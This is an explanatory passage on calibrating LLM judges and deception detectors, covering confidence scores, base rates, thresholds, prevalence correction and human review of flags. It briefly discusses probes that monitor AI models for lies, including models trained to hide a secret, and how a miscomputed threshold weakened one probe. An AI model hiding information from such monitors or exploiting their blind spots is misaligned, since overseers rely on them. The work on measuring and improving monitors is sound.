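*VERDI* (Qi, Dantsev and Sun, 2026) reports that token probabilities rise above 0.999 when a judge has to give its verdict in a fixed data format, which leaves almost no difference between sure and doubtful verdicts. On three Qwen models, the probabilities were higher for wrong verdicts than for right ones more often than not (AUROC 0.32 to 0.49). Qi and colleagues instead estimated confidence from the judge's written checks, for example by testing whether the individual steps agree with the final verdict. That raised the AUROC on the Qwen models to between 0.56 and 0.70.

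Many developers can no longer use token probabilities as confidence scores. *Rethinking Verbalized Confidence for LLM-as-a-Judge* (Hsiao, 2026) reports that Google stopped returning them with Gemini 3.0 Pro, that Anthropic has never offered them for Claude, and that OpenAI offers them for GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 only in some configurations. When token probabilities are unavailable, the confidence number a model states in its response is often the only score developers can get.

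### How well judge models are calibrated

Hsiao asked ten judge models whether 2,700 pieces of text were faithful to their sources, and how confident they were in each answer. Calibration error is the average gap between stated probability and the actual share of faithful texts, calculated by sorting the answers by stated probability and dividing them into equal groups. If the stated probabilities in a group average 0.8 but only 70% of its texts are faithful, the group's gap is 10 points.

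The table shows six of the judges. For the last column, the instructions also warned the judge that it had been overconfident in the past and told it to argue both sides before deciding.

| Judge | Balanced accuracy, plain instructions | Calibration error, plain instructions | Calibration error, with warning and debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 81.3% | 8.0% | 4.1% |
| GPT-5.4 | 81.3% | 12.7% | 9.1% |
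| Claude Sonnet 4 | 81.3% | 8.4% | 5.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 81.5% | 10.2% | 8.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 80.7% | 17.7% | 13.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 83.3% | 13.1% | 11.2% |

Three of these judges are equally accurate, yet their calibration errors range from 8.0% to 12.7%. Gemini 3.1 Pro is the most accurate of the ten but has the second-worst calibration. Newer versions of GPT and Claude are no better calibrated than older ones. In *ConfidenceBench* (2026), where 15 models answered 200 questions and stated their confidence, the most accurate model was also not the best calibrated, and newer models were not always better.

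Most of the improvement in the last column came from the warning. It lowered calibration error by about four points on average, while the debate alone made almost no difference. A developer can easily add such a warning, but it is a crude correction because its wording is the same no matter how overconfident the judge is.

Checking a text against its source is close to what the judge in ASSERT does, but none of these tests used deceptive dialogue. Still, with plain instructions, Claude Sonnet 4.5 was most overconfident when it judged a text unfaithful, which is worrying for deception detectors because that verdict is the most like a deception flag.

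### Recalibrating on new material

Developers can correct scores after training. *Temperature scaling* converts a score *s* to log-odds, divides by a constant *T*, and converts the result back. With *T* = 2, a score of 0.8 becomes 0.67. *Platt scaling* multiplies the log-odds by one constant and adds another. For both methods, developers choose the constants that best fit a set of labelled examples.

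Afrin and Shihab tested whether such a correction still works on a different task. They had thirteen judge models output the probability that an answer was correct in eight areas, including mathematics, coding and summarisation. They then fitted corrections in one area and applied them in another, testing 1,176 combinations.

Each stated probability was scored by its squared difference from the outcome, which is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, so lower scores are better. Before correction, the eight main judges, all small models, averaged 0.414, which is worse than the 0.25 they would have scored by always saying 0.5. Correcting the probabilities with Platt scaling fitted in another area made results worse in 34% of cases, compared with 9% for temperature scaling fitted on just 16 labelled examples from the new area.

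Sixteen labels are easy to get when an answer key exists, but they may be harder to get for deception, because someone has to establish which of the new statements are lies. A developer also can't rely on a change in accuracy to reveal that the scores have gone wrong. The difference in accuracy between two areas correlated at only 0.25 with the failure of the correction, and the confidence interval included zero.

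### When lies are rare

Suppose a detector's recall and *specificity* (the share of innocent cases it leaves unflagged) are both 74.4%, the pooled accuracy for human statements reported earlier. Someone uses it to screen 1,000 statements, of which 50 are lies. The detector catches about 37 of the lies, but it also flags 25.6% of the 950 truthful statements, or about 243. Only 37 of the 280 flags are correct, a precision of 13%.

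In general, if *r* is recall, *f* is the false positive rate and *π* is the base rate:

precision = *rπ* / (*rπ* + *f*(1 − *π*))

With the same detector, precision is 74% when half of the statements are lies, 24% when a tenth are, and below 3% when one in a hundred is. The detector's error rates are the same in all three cases, but when lies are rarer, there are more true statements that it can mislabel as lies.

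A real detector shows the same effect. von Schenk, Klockmann and colleagues (2024), in *Lie detection algorithms disrupt the social dynamics of accusation behavior*, trained BERT on the messages about weekend plans described earlier. It flagged 80.8% of the lies but also 47.1% of the truths. Half the messages in their data were lies, and 63% of the flags were right. If 5% of the messages had been lies, 8% of the flags would have been right.

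Accuracy is a misleading measure when lies are rare, because a program that never flags anything still scores well. Loconte and colleagues found that published classifiers adapt poorly to unbalanced data. In their analysis, average accuracy is 83.6% when one label, lie or truth, makes up 90% of a dataset, while always guessing the more common label would be right 90% of the time.

A classifier with 83.6% accuracy may still be useful. If a tenth of the statements are lies, it could reach that accuracy by catching half of the lies and wrongly flagging 12.7% of the true statements. A program that always guesses "truth" would be 90% accurate but catch no lies. The 83.6% figure is therefore a stronger argument against reporting accuracy alone than against the classifiers.

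### Moving the threshold

Raising the threshold reduces false alarms but makes the detector miss more lies. The table shows results at different thresholds for the same detector and the same 1,000 statements, assuming that the scores of lies and truths follow bell curves of equal width. The percentages come from unrounded counts.

| Threshold | Lies caught, of 50 | Truths flagged, of 950 | Share of flags that are right |
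|---|---|---|---|
| Very low | 45 | 464 | 9% |
| As in the example above | 37 | 243 | 13% |
| Higher | 26 | 95 | 21% |
| High | 18 | 48 | 28% |
| Very high | 8 | 10 | 45% |

Even the strictest threshold in the table produces more false accusations than correct ones, and it misses 42 of the 50 lies. To reduce both false accusations and missed lies, the developer needs a better detector or more evidence.

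Researchers often choose the threshold that maximises Youden's *J*, which is recall minus the false positive rate. This is convenient for comparing detectors, but it gives equal weight to recall and specificity, regardless of the base rate or the consequences of each kind of error.

If the scores are calibrated to the material, the threshold can be set by comparing the harm each kind of error does. Let *F* be the harm of a false accusation and *M* the harm of a missed lie. Flagging a statement with probability *p* of being a lie is worthwhile if *pM* is greater than (1 − *p*)*F*, so the threshold should be *F* / (*F* + *M*). An employer who thinks a false accusation is nine times as bad as a missed lie should flag only statements scored above 0.9. With uncalibrated scores, that threshold could be far too strict or far too lenient.

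A judge model's instructions can also act as a threshold, as ASSERT's strict and lenient standards of evidence did. Cooney and colleagues asked their judge for a score from 0 to 10 and counted 8 or more as a lie. They picked 8 by rule of thumb, without tuning it on test data.

### Thresholds from the wrong data

Small details in how researchers set a threshold can greatly change the results. In 2025, Nicholas Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues reported that their probe, listed as the Apollo probe in the earlier table of detectors for AI models, caught at least 96% of lies at a false positive rate of 1%. Cooney and colleagues could reproduce this result only by following the code where it appeared to differ from the paper.

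The probe scores every token in a response, then averages those scores to score the whole response. For a 1% false positive rate, the threshold should be the value that only 1% of ordinary responses exceed. The code instead pooled the tokens of all the responses and used the value that 1% of tokens exceeded. When Cooney and colleagues corrected this, recall on a set of role-play scenarios fell from 96% to 73.2%.

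Since recall fell, the corrected threshold must have been higher. This is slightly surprising, because single tokens usually vary more than averages. A possible explanation is that long responses dominate the pooled tokens. In an invented example, 98 long responses of 200 tokens each have low scores, and two short responses of five tokens each have high scores. The short responses contain 0.05% of the tokens, so a threshold that 1% of tokens exceed could lie among the low scores. It would then flag both short responses, and possibly some long ones, giving a false positive rate of at least 2%.

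A threshold calculated correctly on one kind of text can still be wrong for another. Cooney and colleagues set three of their detectors to flag 1% of responses to ordinary chatbot requests, then applied them to the responses of the models trained to hide a secret. The Apollo probe's balanced accuracy was 0.52, barely above chance, but its AUROC, which doesn't depend on a threshold, was 0.75.

Under the bell-curve assumption, an AUROC of 0.75 allows a balanced accuracy of about 68% at the best threshold, but only about 54% at one that flags 1% of honest answers. The Apollo probe's poor result is therefore probably due largely to its strict threshold. The result still matters, because an auditor who sets the threshold the same way would get the same performance.

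### Errors over a whole conversation

Even a false positive rate of 1% per turn adds up over a conversation. If errors are independent, about 18% of innocent 20-turn transcripts would get at least one false flag (1 − 0.99<sup>20</sup>). A company that screened 10,000 such conversations a day would have about 1,800 false alarms to review.

A detector's errors are probably not fully independent. If it mistakes a speaker's cautious style for deception, it may flag several of that speaker's turns and none of anyone else's, so the same number of false flags would fall on fewer transcripts. In the extreme case, where it flags either all of a transcript's turns or none, only 1% of innocent transcripts would get a flag. The false-flag rate per transcript therefore has to come from a test on whole transcripts.

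If errors are independent, keeping the false-flag rate at 1% per transcript would require a rate of about 0.05% per turn, or one false flag in 2,000 turns. Alternatively, requiring at least two flagged turns before flagging a transcript lowers the share of innocent transcripts flagged from 18% to 1.7%, but it will usually miss a speaker who tells one important lie.

Repeated checks help catch persistent liars. If a detector has a recall of only 30% per lie and its errors are independent, it has an 83% chance of catching at least one of five lies.

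### Estimating how common deception is

Researchers often want to know how common deception is, not which statements are deceptive. Because of false alarms and missed lies, the share of flagged statements is a poor estimate. If *p* is the share flagged, then:

*p* = *rπ* + *f*(1 − *π*)

The first term is the lies that the detector catches and the second is the truths that it wrongly flags. Solving for the true rate *π* gives the *Rogan-Gladen correction*, a formula from 1978:

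*π* = (*p* − *f*) / (*r* − *f*)

Suppose the 74.4% detector flags 30% of statements. If its recall and specificity are both 74.4%, the estimated true rate of lying is (0.30 − 0.256) / (0.744 − 0.256) = 0.09, or 9%. Reporting the share of flagged statements as the rate of lying would therefore overstate it more than threefold. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) recommends this correction for judge models, with recall and specificity measured on a human-labelled sample.

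The correction is very sensitive to errors in those measurements. If researchers estimated the false positive rate of 25.6% from 100 true statements, the margin of error would be nearly nine percentage points either way. If the real rate were 17%, the same 30% flag rate would imply that 23% of statements are lies. If the real rate were 30% or more, the flag rate would be consistent with no lies at all.

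The formula can also give an impossible answer. If the detector flags only 20% of statements, less than its assumed false positive rate, the estimate is −11%. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) used the correction to estimate how often reviewers of scientific papers make similar comments, and set negative results to zero. A negative estimate can arise by chance when the true rate is low, but it may also mean that the assumed error rates don't fit the material.

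The denominator, *r* − *f*, is again Youden's *J*. When *J* is close to zero, small measurement errors produce large errors in the estimate. At zero the formula gives no estimate, because the detector flags lies and truths at the same rate and its flags provide no information about how many lies there are.

*Catching One in Five* (2026) describes a judge model that checked the conversations of AI agents handling transactions and flagged nothing in one batch. No correction can recover the true rate from zero flags. The judge's recall elsewhere was about 20%, so if it had flagged one case in ten, the true rate might have been between 29% and 56%. This range is only a rough illustration, because recall was measured per type of defect and the correction formula needs recall per turn.

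The false positive rate matters most when the behaviour is rare. A detector with 90% recall and a 2% false positive rate, used on material where 0.5% of statements are deceptive, flags 2.4% of statements, nearly five times the true rate. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content* (2026) warns that correcting this figure for the detector's error rates will also give a wrong result if those rates come from a convenience sample that is easier or harder to label than the real material.

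### Comparing two groups

Comparisons between speakers or models are even riskier if researchers assume that a detector has the same error rates for both. Suppose the 74.4% detector wrongly flags 25.6% of model A's honest statements, but only 15% of model B's because B writes more plainly. Model A lies in 10% of its statements and B in 15%. The detector flags about 30% of A's statements and 24% of B's. If researchers correct both figures using A's error rates, they get 10% for A and a negative number for B, so B appears never to lie even though it lies more often than A.

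Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, found a reversal of this kind in real data. Judge models graded two other models' answers to biology questions. For one judge, Youden's *J* was 0.38 on answers by Qwen 2.5 7B but 0.09 on those by Gemma 3 12B. Applying a single set of error rates to both produced a confident estimate in the wrong direction. Fiedler recommends measuring *J* separately for each model and publishing the difference. That requires labelled examples from every model, which removes much of the saving from sharing error rates.

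The same caution applies to comparisons between groups, because some groups may hedge more than others. A corrected rate also doesn't show which individual flags are right.

### Alternatives to a single cut-off

Detectors can use confidence scores to choose which cases to check again. AsymVerify, a system in the SemEval-2026 competition on evasive answers, first had GPT-5.2 label each answer and state its confidence. When confidence was low or medium, the system checked answers labelled clear for signs of ambiguity and answers labelled ambivalent for signs of directness. Thomas and colleagues report that this selective checking cut the number of calls to the model by about half, and the system was among the top three on the clarity levels. However, it never rechecked confident mistakes, a weakness that matters more the more overconfident the model is.

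A detector can also *abstain*, leaving statements with middling scores to a person. Suppose the 74.4% detector flags statements above the "high" threshold in the earlier table, passes those below the "very low" one, and refers the rest. Of the 1,000 statements, it would flag 66, pass 491 (five of them lies) and leave 443 for people to read. Abstaining reduces missed lies, but because lies are rare, only 28% of the automatic flags would be right.

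Referral also depends on good confidence scores. *Calibrating LLM Judges* (2025) argues that calibrated judges would let developers send easy cases to cheap models and save expensive models and human reviewers for uncertain ones. It reports that a simple probe was much better calibrated than the judge's stated confidence.

Milner and colleagues describe a tool for journalists whose classifier gives a confidence score to each pairing of a sentence and a persuasion technique. The user moves a slider to set how high the score must be before the tool highlights the sentence. This suits someone exploring a text, because an extra highlight does no harm. It would be a poor basis for accusations, because two users could get different results from the same article, and users can't tell from the slider's position how many highlights are wrong.

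An organisation that uses a detector to make decisions about people may prefer to set a maximum false positive rate before choosing a threshold. Jabarian and Imas (2025) propose this for detectors of AI-written text in *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection*. They adjust each detector's threshold to stay below the maximum, then compare how much AI text the detectors still catch. Of the four detectors they tested on 1,992 passages, only one met a 0.5% limit and still caught AI text reliably.

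The method would work for deception detectors too, but most deception datasets are too small for such a strict limit. Even if a detector raised no false alarms on 600 honest statements, its actual false positive rate could be as high as 0.5% (the upper end of a 95% interval). The 121 court transcripts described earlier are far too few to establish a rate that low.

### People who review the flags

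Organisations often have a person check a detector's flags before acting on them, but the evidence that this improves accuracy is weak. In *Humans incorrectly reject confident accusatory AI judgments*, 373 people each read ten short statements about real-life experiences, along with a detector's verdict and confidence, and then gave their own verdict on the same scale. Setionago (2026), in *Humans actively undermine AI lie detectors*, reports that participants who worked with an accurate detector were right 76% of the time, compared with 90% for the detector alone. Those who worked with a weak detector were right 57% of the time, compared with 54% for the detector alone.

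People's judgments differed most from the detector's when its confidence was high, especially when it labeled a statement a lie. The scale may explain part of this pattern, because a verdict near the end of a scale can be moved much in only one direction. But the scale can't explain the loss of 14 percentage points in accuracy, which could happen only if people reversed many correct verdicts. The participants had nothing to gain from being right, so professionals might behave differently.

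von Schenk and colleagues did pay for correct answers. They had 2,040 people judge one message each about weekend plans, and half of the messages were lies. Some people saw no verdict from the detector, some saw it automatically, and others could buy it for £0.05. About a third of those given the option asked for it.

| Who judged | Accused the author | Accused when the detector said "lie" | Accuracy |
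|---|---|---|---|
| People without the detector | 19.2% | – | 46.5% |
| People who saw the verdict automatically | 30.4% | 40.2% | 56.5% |
| People who asked for the verdict and got it | 58.1% | 84.9% | 58.1% |
| The detector alone | 63.9% | 100% | 66.9% |

People who were shown the detector's verdict without having to ask ignored most of its accusations and were about ten points less accurate than the detector. Those who asked for the verdict usually followed it. They did not seem more suspicious by nature, since people who asked but got no verdict accused authors only slightly more often than those who did not ask, a difference that could be due to chance.

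Following the detector was reasonable for someone who wanted the bonus, but it was bad for honest authors. Without the detector, people accused about 23% of honest authors. The detector flagged 47% of true messages, so people who asked for its verdict accused about 43% of honest authors, if they followed correct and incorrect verdicts equally often.

How a system presents its verdict can affect people's judgments. *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process*, a study of judgments about criminal defendants, found that people who decided before seeing an incorrect AI assessment were more accurate than those who saw it first. Fregosi, Vicente and colleagues (2026), in *Too Sure for Our Own Good*, found that low or badly calibrated confidence led people to reject correct advice. It therefore seems sensible to ask reviewers for their own verdict first, although neither study tested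 lie detectors.

Reviewers who see only the transcript can do little to offset a low base rate, even if their errors are unrelated to the detector's. Suppose such reviewers check the 280 flags from the 1,000 statements and are as accurate as the judges in Bond and DePaulo's review, who caught 48% of lies and wrongly disbelieved 39% of truths. They would uphold about 18 of the 37 correct flags and 95 of the 243 false ones. Precision would rise only from 13% to 16%, and the reviewers would accept as true more than half of the lies that the detector caught. A reviewer who could ask the garage for the seller's invoice would do much better.
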